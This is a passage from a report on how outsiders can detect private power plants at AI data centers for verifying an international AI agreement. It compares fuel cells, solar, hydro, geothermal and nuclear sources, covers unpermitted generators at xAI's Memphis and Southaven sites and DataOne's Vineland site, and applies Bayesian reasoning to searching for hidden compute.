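The data center may also lack the usual rows of diesel generators, because Project Jupiter's developers expect the fuel cells to provide backup power too. Counting the cells can be misleading because some are spares, as with turbines. In October 2026, Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases* proposed a cap on the plant's output that would leave the planned computing capacity unchanged. A 35% cut implies about 1,600 MW of output, so the draft permit overstated the site's needs by about half.

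### Permits and purchases

Air permits are a weaker trace for fuel cells than for turbines. Even Project Jupiter's 2,462 MW plant would stay below the 250-ton threshold for the long federal construction review, while 56 MW of turbines without SCR would reach it. Project Jupiter's plant needs a state construction permit, but New Mexico generally requires one only for sources that could emit more than 25 tons a year or 10 pounds an hour of a regulated pollutant. A 100 MW fuel cell plant would emit about 6.5 tons of carbon monoxide and 1.5 tons of NOx a year, so it might not need a construction permit.

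Where a permit exists, it can be very informative. The New Mexico draft names Bloom as the plant's operator and requires continuous measurement of the gas entering the plant and the electricity leaving it. The New Mexico Environment Department also lists a dozen associated companies, including Oracle's American subsidiary, a list that would help an analyst who knew only the name of the plant's owner, Yucca Growth Infrastructure. The permit was still pending in November, when the state and the developers asked to delay the public hearing. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reports that finished buildings on the campus had no power.

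Purchase records are stronger because one company, Bloom, supplies nearly all the fuel cells that outsiders have identified at American data centers. A plant near Cheyenne, Wyoming, left several public records before anyone announced that it was for Google:

- September 2025: BFC Power applied to the state for permission to build a Bloom fuel cell plant, according to Cleanview.
- January 2026: County commissioners approved the site plans. The utility American Electric Power (AEP) disclosed a $2.65 billion fuel cell purchase and a 20-year contract to sell the plant's full output, but did not name the customer, Reuters reported.
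- October 2026: AEP announced a 702 MW plant for Google, costing about $4 billion (dpa-AFX's *American Electric Power To Build $4 Bln Google Fuel Cell Project* (2026)).
- November 2026: Google announced its data center, a $17 billion investment, in Walter (2026), *Investing in Wyoming’s infrastructure, energy and workforce*.

An analyst could have known the plant's location, technology and approximate cost nine months before the customer's name was public, but the size was easier to get wrong. AEP's 2024 agreement with Bloom covered 100 MW with an option for another 900 MW, and AEP used only part of the option for Cheyenne. Treating the option as the plant's capacity would have overestimated it by 28%.

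*AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant* (Williams, 2026) reports that another utility, Black Hills, will provide up to 590 MW of grid service, so the site will not be off-grid. AEP plans to capture the plant's CO2 but has not said how much. Fuel cells suit carbon capture because their spent fuel stream is about 95% CO2 once dried. Effective capture would remove the last gas plume that a satellite could measure, but an analyst could still look for a pipeline or injection well for the captured CO2.

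Orders may give little warning. Bloom Energy (2025) promised Oracle enough equipment to power an entire data center within 90 days, and Fortune (2025) notes that operators can later move the units to other sites. Announcements can also omit locations. In November 2026, NTT DATA agreed to install 900 MW of Bloom cells at several data centers around the world, with shipments starting in 2027.

The linear generator, another low-NOx machine, compresses fuel and air until they react without a flame. AEP has agreed to buy up to 1.6 GW of these generators from Mainspring Energy over eight years, according to Howland (2026), in *AEP in deal to buy up to 1.6 GW*. Linear generators still need fuel, and they emit CO2 if they run on natural gas.

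### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power removes the fuel and the exhaust but takes up an enormous amount of land. A solar farm's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. At 25%, which is typical of a sunny American site, and with a tenth of the electricity lost in batteries and wiring, a steady 100 MW would require:

- 100 MW × 24 hours × 1.1 = 2,640 MWh of solar electricity per day
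- 2,640 MWh ÷ (24 hours × 0.25) = 440 MW of panels
- 440 MW ÷ 210 watts per square meter = 2.1 square km of panel surface
- 440 MW × 2–3 hectares per MW = 9–13 square km of land, including the gaps between rows
- 100 MW × 16 hours = 1,600 MWh of batteries, or 400 containers of 4 MWh each

That covers an average day, but if the capacity factor fell to 15% in winter, the same panels could support only about 60 MW. Three cloudy days at a quarter of normal output would leave a shortfall of more than 5,000 MWh, three times what the batteries hold. The operator could buy more batteries, run fewer chips or use diesel generators. Covering the shortfall with diesel would take about 400,000 gallons, or 53 truckloads, so there would again be occasional fuel deliveries to detect.

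The panels would be obvious even in free 10-meter images, where they and the land between them would fill about 100,000 pixels. Even a 10 MW site, too small for the gas-measuring satellites to detect, would need about a square kilometer. Telling the panels from those of an ordinary solar farm is harder. Useful clues are an unusually large battery yard, a windowless building with cooling equipment, and no power line leading away. A buried cable to a data center several kilometers away would make the connection harder to see.

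The site would also need to buy more than 700,000 panels of 600 watts each, lease land and, in many places, get planning approval. But many companies mass-produce panels, so an order for 440 MW of them is less distinctive than an order for 100 MW of fuel cells. A state that makes its own panels and batteries could keep the records of all this to itself, but it would still have to put the panels in the open.

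### Hydropower and geothermal plants

Captive hydropower is a dam or river plant that serves one customer, as some dams have long done for aluminum smelters. Its output depends on the flow of water and the height it falls. Generating 100 MW from a 100-meter drop takes about 113 cubic meters of water a second, while a 500-meter drop needs a fifth as much. River flow varies with the seasons. A plant that averages 40% of its capacity would need 250 MW of turbines to average 100 MW, plus a reservoir or other backup for dry months.

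A new dam and its reservoir are easy to see, but an operator could connect a data center to an existing dam without changing anything at the dam. The main traces would then be a new building nearby and a fall in the power the dam sends to the grid. In the United States, most hydropower plants that are not federally owned need a license from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). River gauges can show how much water is available, which limits the plant's output.

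Geothermal plants use hot water or steam from underground. At about 5 MW per well, a 100 MW plant would need 20 production wells, plus others to return the water. The drilling rigs, pipes and well pads are visible from above, and drilling usually requires permits. Only some places have suitable geology, which narrows the search, though newer methods that fracture hot rock are making more sites possible.

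Geothermal power can release far more heat than gas power because its source is relatively cool and the conversion is inefficient. At 12% efficiency, a 100 MW plant would shed more than 700 MW of heat, over three times as much as simple-cycle turbines. The heat would leave at a low temperature through large banks of fans or cooling towers, which are easier to recognize by their size than by their warmth. Some plants also release CO2 from underground, but those that keep the water in a closed loop release almost none.

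### Naval reactors as a hidden power supply

A nuclear plant needs no regular fuel deliveries and emits no NO2 or CO2, so it is the most serious problem for the detection methods in earlier sections. Scher and Thiergart base their concern about covert generation on American naval reactors. They count at least 100 of these reactors, each producing up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

Nuclear-powered warships show that compact reactors of the right size exist and that navies can run them for decades. They are weaker evidence that a state could quickly use such a reactor for a data center, because most of their steam drives propellers, not generators. The two reactors on a Nimitz-class carrier, for example, deliver about 194 MW to the propeller shafts. To turn that power into electricity, a navy would have to replace the propulsion turbines with generators or build a new plant around the same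 reactor design. Using existing ships would also take them out of service, which rival navies would probably notice.

Russia has adapted ship reactors to supply power on land. The *Akademik Lomonosov*, a barge with two reactors based on an icebreaker design, supplies up to 70 MW to the Arctic town of Pevek. A 100 MW site would need three such reactors, not counting a spare. The barge is easy to photograph at its dock, but a similar reactor inside a naval base would be much harder to distinguish from the base's normal equipment.

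A reactor can't avoid leaving a trace of heat. A large modern reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity, while those on the barge convert less than a quarter. A 100 MW supply would therefore release 200 to 330 MW of heat at the reactor, as much as or more than simple-cycle turbines. Seawater flowing at 5 to 8 cubic meters a second would carry that heat away if it warmed by 10°C. A thermal satellite might detect the warm water near a surface outlet, but tides, deep discharge or a neighboring power station could hide it.

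Reactors also emit antineutrinos, particles that no shielding can stop but that are extremely hard to detect. A 1,000-ton detector 10 km from a reactor of this size would register only a few a day, so this method could at best help check a suspected site.

### Nuclear fuel, safeguards and licenses

A 100 MW nuclear plant using ordinary reactor fuel needs about 2.5 tons of enriched uranium a year, which fits on one truck. Some American submarine reactors run for more than 30 years without refueling. Watching the roads for fuel deliveries would therefore be almost useless, and an analyst would have to look for the fuel at the enrichment or fuel fabrication plant.

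International inspectors already watch many of those plants. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and civilian reactors to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an undeclared reactor would be a serious violation whatever it powered. The rules let a state withdraw material from inspection for naval propulsion, but a land-based reactor powering a data center would not clearly qualify.

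Nuclear safeguards are weakest in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, which include the United States, China and Russia. These states choose which facilities to open to inspectors and can leave out military ones. They are also among the states most able to build a large secret AI project, so an AI treaty might need safeguards there most.

Commercial reactors in the United States need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and much of the application is public. Military reactors can operate without this license. A 2025 executive order directed the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by September 2028, so a small reactor on a military site may soon be less suspicious.

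### Microreactors in late 2026

Microreactors are nuclear reactors, usually of 1 to 20 MW, that developers intend to build in factories and deliver largely assembled. A 100 MW site would need at least five, and probably several spares. As of early December 2026, no microreactor appears to have powered a commercial data center. Several developers are building test reactors, but running a brief test is much easier than supplying steady power to thousands of chips.

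Many designs also need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, above the level in most commercial fuel. Few plants make it, so their customer lists would be a good place to look for new reactors.

The larger nuclear projects for AI are also years away. Walton (2026), in *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy*, reports that AEP, Amazon and the reactor developer X-energy signed an agreement in October 2026 for a 960 MW plant in Indiana, but Amazon will buy the power only if the project goes ahead. For the next few years, a covert nuclear supply is therefore realistic mainly for states with naval or other military reactors.

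### Traces compared

The next table compares each source with a 100 MW plant of simple-cycle gas turbines, leaving out any backup generators.

| Trace | Fuel cells | Solar and batteries | Hydropower | Geothermal | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular fuel supply | Keeps, about 40% less gas | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes; rare refueling |
| NO2 | Removes nearly all | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes |
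| CO2 | Keeps, 35–37 tons per hour without capture | Removes | Removes | Removes most or all | Removes |
| Heat at the power plant | Keeps, 91 MW | Removes most | Removes most | Adds, over 700 MW in total | Keeps, 200–330 MW |
| Heat from computers and cooling | Keeps, 100 MW | Keeps, 100 MW | Keeps, 100 MW | Keeps, 100 MW | Keeps, 100 MW |
| View from above | Adds about 310 container-sized units | Adds 9–13 square km of panels | Adds a dam or river works | Adds wells, pipes and large coolers | Adds a reactor building or vessel, and cooling works |
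| Records | Keeps gas contracts; adds orders from few makers; may remove the air permit | Adds land, panel and battery purchases | Adds water rights and dam licenses | Adds drilling permits | Adds enrichment records, and licenses or safeguards for civilian plants |

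## How unpermitted generators in Memphis, Southaven and Vineland were found

Since 2024, outsiders have shown that xAI and DataOne ran gas generators at AI data centers without air permits. xAI ran them in Memphis, Tennessee, and then in Southaven, Mississippi, and DataOne ran them in Vineland, New Jersey. Both companies have argued that they needed no permits. The dates in each case show how long generators can run at a known site before the public has proof.

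### Colossus 1 in Memphis

xAI announced its first Memphis data center in June 2024 and had it running in July. The site had a reported capacity of 150 MW but a grid connection of only 8 MW until November, according to Data Center Dynamics. Anyone who knew both figures could work out that the site was either generating most of its own power or sitting mostly idle.

In August 2024, about a month after xAI's data center opened, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, told the county health department that it believed xAI had 18 gas generators on site without a permit. County officials held that temporary turbines did not need one, so the dispute was more about what the law required than about whether the turbines existed.

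xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. An analyst who relied on that application would have missed more than half the fleet, because photographs taken from a plane in March showed 35 turbines. The law center put their combined capacity at 422 MW.

The photographs could not show how many turbines were running. Memphis's mayor said that xAI was using only 15 and storing the rest. In April, the law center released thermal images in which it counted 33 hot turbines. *'A different set of rules'*, by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, puts the number at "more than 30". Either count rules out the mayor's explanation, at least for the day of the flight.

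The NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue. The health department granted the permit for 15 turbines in July, and community groups appealed. A lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center told Scientific American, for *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, that xAI removed the temporary turbines at about the time similar machines began appearing in Mississippi.

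### Southaven, Mississippi

Before the first turbine reached Southaven, an xAI manager gave outsiders a strong hint of the company's plans by saying publicly in July 2025 that it would copy and paste its Colossus 1 approach at Colossus 2, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*.

The state knew more. Lawyers for the NAACP used public records requests to obtain the regulator's correspondence, and they reconstruct it in the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026):

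- **July 25, 2025:** xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it planned to use portable gas turbines, without giving their number, model or capacity.
- **July 29:** The department agreed in a letter that the turbines needed no permit if each stayed on a trailer and was meant to leave within 12 months.
- **August 1:** The first turbines began to arrive.
- **September 10:** xAI's consultant reported a plan for 18 turbines and named the three models.
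- **December 11:** The consultant reported that the 18 were operational and that nine more would arrive within a week.

The department's emails therefore contained much of what a permit file would have, but nobody outside the department could read them without making a request. The emails were also imprecise about the capacity of the 18 turbines, which the consultant first gave as 400.5 MW and later as at least 354 MW.

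People nearby had less exact information. Krystal Polk, whose family home faces the site, told Floodlight that she first learned of the project when black fences went up. The fences block most of the view from the road, but the turbines' stacks rise above them and neighbors can hear the turbines. Some local officials knew about the project earlier but could not discuss it. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before the project became public.

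The earliest dated images in the NAACP's notice are from a flight on October 31, 2025, three months after the first delivery. An ordinary photograph showed 18 turbines, and a thermal image showed at least nine running. In late January 2026, Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the site and found 15 of 27 turbines running. Less than two weeks earlier, EPA had repeated that such turbines need permits. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13 with a satellite image, taken four days earlier, that also showed 27 turbines.

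Outsiders' counts then fell behind the number of generators on site. The next table compares those counts with the number that xAI's consultant reported or the state counted at the time.

| Date | Turbines on site | Outsiders' count |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 18 | 18, from the air |
| February 2026 | 27 | 27, by satellite |
| May 2026 | 46 | 33, in the NAACP's request for an injunction |
| July 2026 | 69 | 59, in press reports |

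According to Stanciuc (2026), regulators' emails showed that xAI was running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice as many as it had acknowledged. From May to July, the company added roughly one turbine every three days, which is too fast to track with a flight every few months.

The state approved 41 permanent turbines for the same site in March 2026. More than 300 people had attended the public hearing, and every speaker opposed the permit.

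On July 30, just before the first temporary turbines reached their 12-month limit, state officials signed an agreement that let 13 of them run until the end of the year. It also set a timetable for retiring the rest, with the newest allowed to stay until July 2027. A second agreed order followed in September. SpaceXAI said removing the whole fleet would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

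### The legal dispute over Southaven

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026, alleging that they installed at least 27 turbines without permits. It says the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the usual threshold for a major source. The NAACP is seeking pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

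These emission figures are poor evidence of how much computing the site was doing. The law counts what a plant could emit, so the plaintiffs did not have to show how often the turbines ran. For the larger fleet of July 2026, WPLN, a Nashville public radio station, gives two estimates of annual NOx emissions, about 4,400 tons based on xAI's own emission data and about 5,300 tons based on the turbine models visible in aerial images.

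xAI argues that the turbines are mobile because they sit on trailers, and that it relied on the state's letter. It also argues that the NAACP has no right to sue and that citizen lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional. Mississippi's regulator supports the exemption. It told Floodlight that state law classes the turbines as portable units and that EPA's January rule did not change this.

The NAACP replies that Mississippi's federally approved air plan has 15 exclusions from its permit requirement, none of which covers temporary equipment. The plan excludes "mobile sources", but the NAACP takes that term to mean vehicles such as cars and trucks, not a power plant on wheels. It also argues that a state regulator cannot waive a federal requirement by letter.

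The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in June, arguing that shutting down the turbines would threaten national security. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's Grok was one of only four frontier models able to support national security work. On October 19, the court let the department take part but ruled that the department could not end the lawsuit on its own authority, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP.

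On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that this position did not bind the court and that the turbines are not mobile sources. She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026), so the claims will proceed.

The ruling affects detection because exempting turbines from permits removes a public record of them. If courts continue to read the plan this way, an operator in Mississippi would have to apply for a permit before bringing in trailer-mounted turbines, and outsiders could look up the turbine models without a records request. A new EPA rule could still reverse that.

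### DataOne in Vineland

DataOne's site in Vineland, about 40 miles from Philadelphia, is the largest AI data center planned in New Jersey. It is due to supply computing to Microsoft through Nebius, a Dutch infrastructure company.

The site's permit file covered a different plant. DataOne had applied to install more than 30 large Bergen engines but withdrew the application in May 2026 after regulators found deficiencies. It now plans to use 300 MW of Bloom fuel cells. Neither plan mentioned the smaller generators already running there, so someone who checked the file might have concluded that the site had no power plant yet.

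The next table combines Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* with *NJ data center emitted staggering amounts of air pollution*, a later report by one of Floodlight's journalists (Simon, 2026).

| Date | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | First generators arrive | DataOne and its suppliers |
| October 2025 | 16 start running | DataOne and its suppliers |
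| November 2025 | A couple living nearby start complaining about noise | Neighbors, without knowing the cause |
| December 2025 | State inspectors visit and do not report any generators | Nobody new |
| February 2026 | 16 more start running | DataOne and its suppliers |
| From March 2026 | Residents file more than 100 noise complaints, many blaming generators | The county health department |
| June 2026 | All 62 have now run; a thermal drone records about 25 running | A private data company |
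| July 29, 2026 | Inspectors see the generators | The state |
| August 27, 2026 | Floodlight publishes its own thermal footage | The public |

Floodlight flew its drone alongside the site in mid-August and found that at least 45 of the 62 generators were hot. It then asked the state's Department of Environmental Protection, which confirmed that it had issued no permits and was reviewing no applications. Maintenance logs suggested that the first generators had started in October.

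The best evidence for the dates is a letter that DataOne sent to the state a day after publication, which Floodlight later obtained. The letter is credible on this point because admitting that the generators had run for so long was against the company's interest.

It also contradicts part of the state's account. The department said the generators were not present at the December inspection (Hayes, 2026, *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*), but by DataOne's dates, 16 generators the size of tractor-trailers had been running since October. The inspectors may have visited another part of the site or not recognized the generators. The department declined to comment.

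On September 22, the state fined DataOne $1.07 million and gave it 45 days to get permits or stop running the generators, which it could use in the meantime. A DataOne spokesperson disagreed with the finding but promised to apply for permits (Simon, 2026, *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*). DataOne later asked for a hearing and argued that it needed no permits. It was still running the generators on November 5, the day before the deadline (Simon, 2026, *The investigation into the NJ data center emitting staggering amounts of pollution*).

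The generators total nearly 123 MW, or about 2 MW each, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026). DataOne reported just over 46,000 running hours across all the generators before the July inspection, an average of six or seven running at a time, or roughly 13 MW. By mid-August, the 45 hot generators could have been producing up to 90 MW.

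This light use may explain why a Vineland data hall's cooling units were cold when SynMax checked them by drone in March 2026, even though 32 generators had already started. If the hall was part of DataOne's site, the generators may have been powering tests, construction or another building.

Satellite measurements of NOx would not have helped at that stage. Xiaomeng Jin, an environmental scientist at Rutgers University, estimated that the generators had emitted about 140 tons of NOx. That averages less than 20 kg an hour over the period, far too little for current satellites to detect.

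### From first operation to public proof

The next table counts proof as a published thermal image of the generators running. Earlier images from another source would shorten the delays.

| | Colossus 1 | Southaven | Vineland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators first ran | Around July 2024 | August–October 2025 | October 2025 |
| First trace outside the company | Small grid connection for the load | xAI's email to the regulator | Noise |
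| First official knowledge | August 2024, from a complaint | July 2025, before delivery | July 2026, from an inspection |
| Public proof | April 2025 | By mid-February 2026 | August 2026 |
| Delay to public proof | About 9 months | About 4–6 months | About 10–11 months |

A large training run usually takes a few months, so an operator could have finished one at any of these sites before the public had proof of how the site was powered.

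Noise has a poor record for estimating size, but it was a useful early sign in Vineland. Neighbors complained of a hum roughly a month after the first generators started, nine months before the thermal footage was published. A hum has many possible causes, though, and the complaints did not lead to proof until someone filmed the site with a thermal camera.

Thermal imaging was decisive in Memphis because officials had an innocent explanation for the extra turbines. It was also cheap enough for a small newsroom, Floodlight, which rented a camera for each flight until it bought its own in September 2026.

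The delays were partly due to a lack of effort by officials with legal powers. Mississippi's regulator knew about the turbines from the start and considered them lawful. New Jersey's inspectors were on site two months after the first generators started, and could have asked to see every generator and fuel meter. A regulator actively looking for generators might have found them within weeks.

### Plants that nobody has found

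In all three cases, the public already knew about the data center. xAI advertised Colossus 1 as the world's largest AI supercomputer, and DataOne had gone through a contentious local zoning process. The investigators had to find generators at a known address, which is much easier than finding an unknown data center.

The sites were also close to people. At least ten schools are within two miles of the Southaven plant, and the Vineland generators are about a mile from two schools. A site in a desert or on a military base might have had no neighbors to complain.

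The investigators also depended on American law, which let them fly near the sites, publish what they found and demand officials' emails. A foreign analyst studying a closed country could do none of these and would have to rely mainly on satellites. Among the three sites, satellites are known to have provided comparable evidence only at Southaven, where the February image showed 27 turbines and the later NO2 searches ranked the site first without a tip.

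The cases also cannot show what share of unpermitted plants outsiders find. The public record would look the same whether outsiders found all three plants that existed or only three of 30. The table of delays leaves out plants that stay hidden for years, so its average is probably too short for sites whose operators are trying to avoid notice.

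## Combining the traces to judge a site or a region

Few traces are conclusive alone, so an analyst usually has to combine several weak ones. Their value as evidence depends on whether the analyst is checking a suspected site or searching a region for unknown ones. A row of hot exhaust stacks can be strong evidence that a suspected site runs its own power plant. It is a poor basis for searching a region, because factories also have hot stacks and a region may contain thousands of them.

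### Checking a suspected site

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It needs two figures for each observation. The hit rate is how often the observation turns up at sites that do have a private plant. The false alarm rate is how often it turns up at similar sites that don't. The rule is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

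- New odds = old odds × hit rate ÷ false alarm rate

Suppose an analyst suspects that a windowless building runs on its own 100 MW gas plant. All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration. One in ten earlier tips of this sort proved correct, so the starting probability (the prior) is 10%, or odds of 0.11. The analyst then makes three observations:

- **A thermal image taken at night shows a row of hot stacks.** The hit rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 10%. The odds become 0.11 × 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 0.89, a probability of 47%.
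- **Pipeline data show a steady 26,000 dekatherms a day going to a new delivery point nearby.** The hit rate is 60%, because some plants get their gas in other ways, and the false alarm rate is 5%. The odds become 0.89 × 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 10.7, or 91%.
- **Four months of satellite data show no increase in nitrogen dioxide (NO2).** A 100 MW plant is usually too small for this method, so 80% of such plants would show no increase, compared with 95% of other sites. The odds become 10.7 × 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 9.0, or 90%.

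The missing NO2 barely matters because the method would probably have missed the plant anyway. The other inputs matter a lot:

| Change to the example | After thermal image | After gas data | After NO2 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 91% | 90% |
| Prior of 1% | 7% | 49% | 45% |
| Prior of 50% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Thermal and gas false alarm rates doubled | 31% | 73% | 69% |
| Gas false alarm rate of 40% at sites with hot stacks | 47% | 57% | 53% |

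The last row shows the most realistic problem. A glass factory's furnace produces hot stacks and also needs a steady gas supply, so once the analyst has seen hot stacks, the gas data add much less evidence than the 5% false alarm rate implies. A better follow-up would be to look for something a furnace doesn't need, such as a large bank of chillers.

Nobody appears to have published hit and false alarm rates for detecting private power plants, so any calculation would rest partly on guesses, but it is still worth doing with a range of them. If the resulting probability stays above 80% across that range, the case is fairly strong. If it swings from 50% to 90%, the analyst can see which figure needs better evidence.

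### Counting each source once

Multiplying the odds is valid only if each observation adds new information. Suppose a permit for gas turbines raises the odds tenfold, from 0.11 to 1.1, a probability of 53%. If a newspaper then reports the turbines with the permit as its only source, counting the article as another tenfold increase would wrongly raise the probability to 92%.

It is easy to mistake repeated reports about private power plants for independent evidence. For example, Cleanview's count of more than 100 planned gas plants later appeared in MIT Technology Review and then in a Newsroom America summary, so the three publications contain only one count. An analyst can avoid this mistake by tracing each claim to whoever first observed the fact and keeping one entry per observer.

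Satellite images are valuable partly because they don't depend on what a developer files. The Federation of American Scientists describes them as an independent layer of information that can support data center listings, which vary in accuracy. A turbine count from an image is less independent if the person counting already knows that the permit lists 15, so it is better to count before reading the permit.

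Qiang and colleagues found that contracted pipeline capacity and NO2 both rose in May 2026 at the gas turbine site in Southaven, Mississippi. Pipeline contracts and satellite spectrometer readings have no common source of error, so their agreement is strong evidence that the site was burning more gas.

Agreement between the two satellites that measured the NO2 is weaker evidence about its cause. It makes an instrument fault unlikely, but both satellites would also have detected NO2 from a wildfire or a new factory. Qiang and colleagues checked the effect of wildfires by repeating the analysis without scans that had smoke over the site. This reduced the April-to-July increase only slightly, from 1.10 to 1.00 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter.

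### Searching a region

Now suppose a region has 10,000 large industrial buildings, and two of them have hidden 100 MW plants. An analyst applies the same thermal and gas tests to every building, with the original error rates:

| | Hidden plants flagged | Other buildings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal image | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| Thermal image and gas data | about 1 | 50 |

A building that passes both tests has about a 2% chance of having a hidden plant, while the same evidence gave a 91% chance for the suspected site. The chances differ because hidden plants are much rarer among all buildings than among sites reported in tips (a lower base rate), not because the tests are worse.

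The search is still useful because it reduces 10,000 buildings to 51, few enough for an analyst to examine individually with sharp images, road cameras or questions to fuel suppliers. If a further test with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate also flagged one of these buildings, the chance that it was a covert compute site would rise to about 63%.

Wasil and colleagues compare combined verification methods to layers of Swiss cheese, in which one method covers the holes in another. But adding methods also adds false alarms. Suppose three independent methods have hit rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, each with a 5% false alarm rate. Following up every building flagged by at least one method would catch 88% of hidden plants but produce about 1,400 false leads among the 10,000 buildings. Requiring at least two methods to agree would cut the false leads to about 70, but would catch only 50% of the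 plants. An agency with many inspectors might choose to follow up every flagged building, but a small research group could not.

Real searches have the same problem. The NO2 search that ranked Southaven first covered 227,072 grid cells in its late-summer version. If one cell in a thousand had shown a misleading increase, a pass-or-fail test would have produced about 227 false leads. Qiang and colleagues instead ranked the increases from strongest to weakest. A ranking does not show where on the list the real plants stop, and one large known fleet is too little evidence to estimate how many smaller plants the search missed.

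Software can remove some false leads. *Global Renewables Watch* used one program to find solar farms and wind turbines in satellite images and a second to filter out the first one's mistakes. It drew labeled examples from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit. No comparable public set of examples seems to exist for private power plants at data centers.

Searches that start from news and company records, by contrast, produce few false alarms but can miss the sites that a treaty inspector most wants to find. Epoch AI told 404 Media that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or databases, and that the many sites under 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity.

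### Estimating how many hidden sites exist

A regional search also needs a prior, and the number of smuggled chips gives a rough starting point. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If all 660,000 were off-grid, they would fill about nine sites of 100 MW or 86 of 10 MW.

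The true number of such sites is probably far lower, because a Chinese buyer can run chips smuggled past American export officials in an ordinary data center on the public grid. The estimate is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the number of covert sites that smuggled chips could supply than as a count of those sites.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled a more deliberate effort in which China starts diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could obtain 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. Running that many actual H100s would take almost 2 GW, though newer chips would need much less for the same computing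 capacity. The project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, so a careful analyst would try priors that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### How site size limits a search

The most systematic public analysis of site size is by Koopmanschap and Barten. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into stopping misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. The table below lists the four facility sizes they consider. The data center counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim that they cite, and the last column applies this report's fuel and equipment figures.

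| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Data centers worldwide at or above this size | What an off-grid site would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | No separate estimate | Several large turbines, or dozens of engines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | About five large engines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,325–30,000 | One or two container-sized generators |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | A generator like those on building sites |

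Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Private generation doesn't seem to change this much. A 1 MW site could run on one truckload of compressed gas every two days, which would attract little notice anywhere.

They think that even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if its operator is actively hiding it, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. They give no probability for this range and say that researchers have not studied concealment enough.

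The 10,000 figure is based only on Clymer's classifier test, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, so citing both works for it would again count one source twice.

Investigators can probably trace all but about a million of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner, so a hidden cluster could not be much larger than that unless known owners are hiding chips too. A state could order a company to move chips that analysts have already attributed to it, and knowing the owner would not show where the chips went.

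They argue, more encouragingly, that if an agreement tracked every new chip reliably, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Inspectors could then use methods that would be too slow to stop a training run already under way, such as averaging months of satellite data.

### Utility records and the traces that replace them

Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records and satellite images as independent checks, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. They say an operator can evade power monitoring fairly easily at any scale by generating off-grid. Off-grid generation does avoid the utility's records, but a large plant that burns fuel leaves other records.

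| Evidence | Who holds it | When it is available | Can a state withhold it from other states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter readings | Electric utility | Within hours or at the next bill | Yes |
| Generator orders and leases | Maker or lessor | Often months before start-up | Only if the supplier is under its control |
| Air permit | Environmental agency | Before start-up, if the operator applies | Yes |
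| Gas deliveries | Pipeline company or fuel supplier | Often the same day | Yes |
| Sharp optical and thermal images | Satellite companies | Days or weeks, depending on clouds | Not if foreign satellites take them |
| NO2 measurements | Space agencies | After months of averaging | Not if foreign satellites take them |
| CO2 images | Satellite operators and Carbon Mapper | About a month after a clear image | Not if foreign satellites take them |

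A company that only wants commercial secrecy can make its power use more visible to the public by generating its own electricity. Utilities generally keep a customer's electricity use confidential, while an off-grid gas plant may leave a public air permit and daily gas postings. Researchers could estimate Southaven's load from such postings, but could not have done so from public records if the site had bought its power from a utility.

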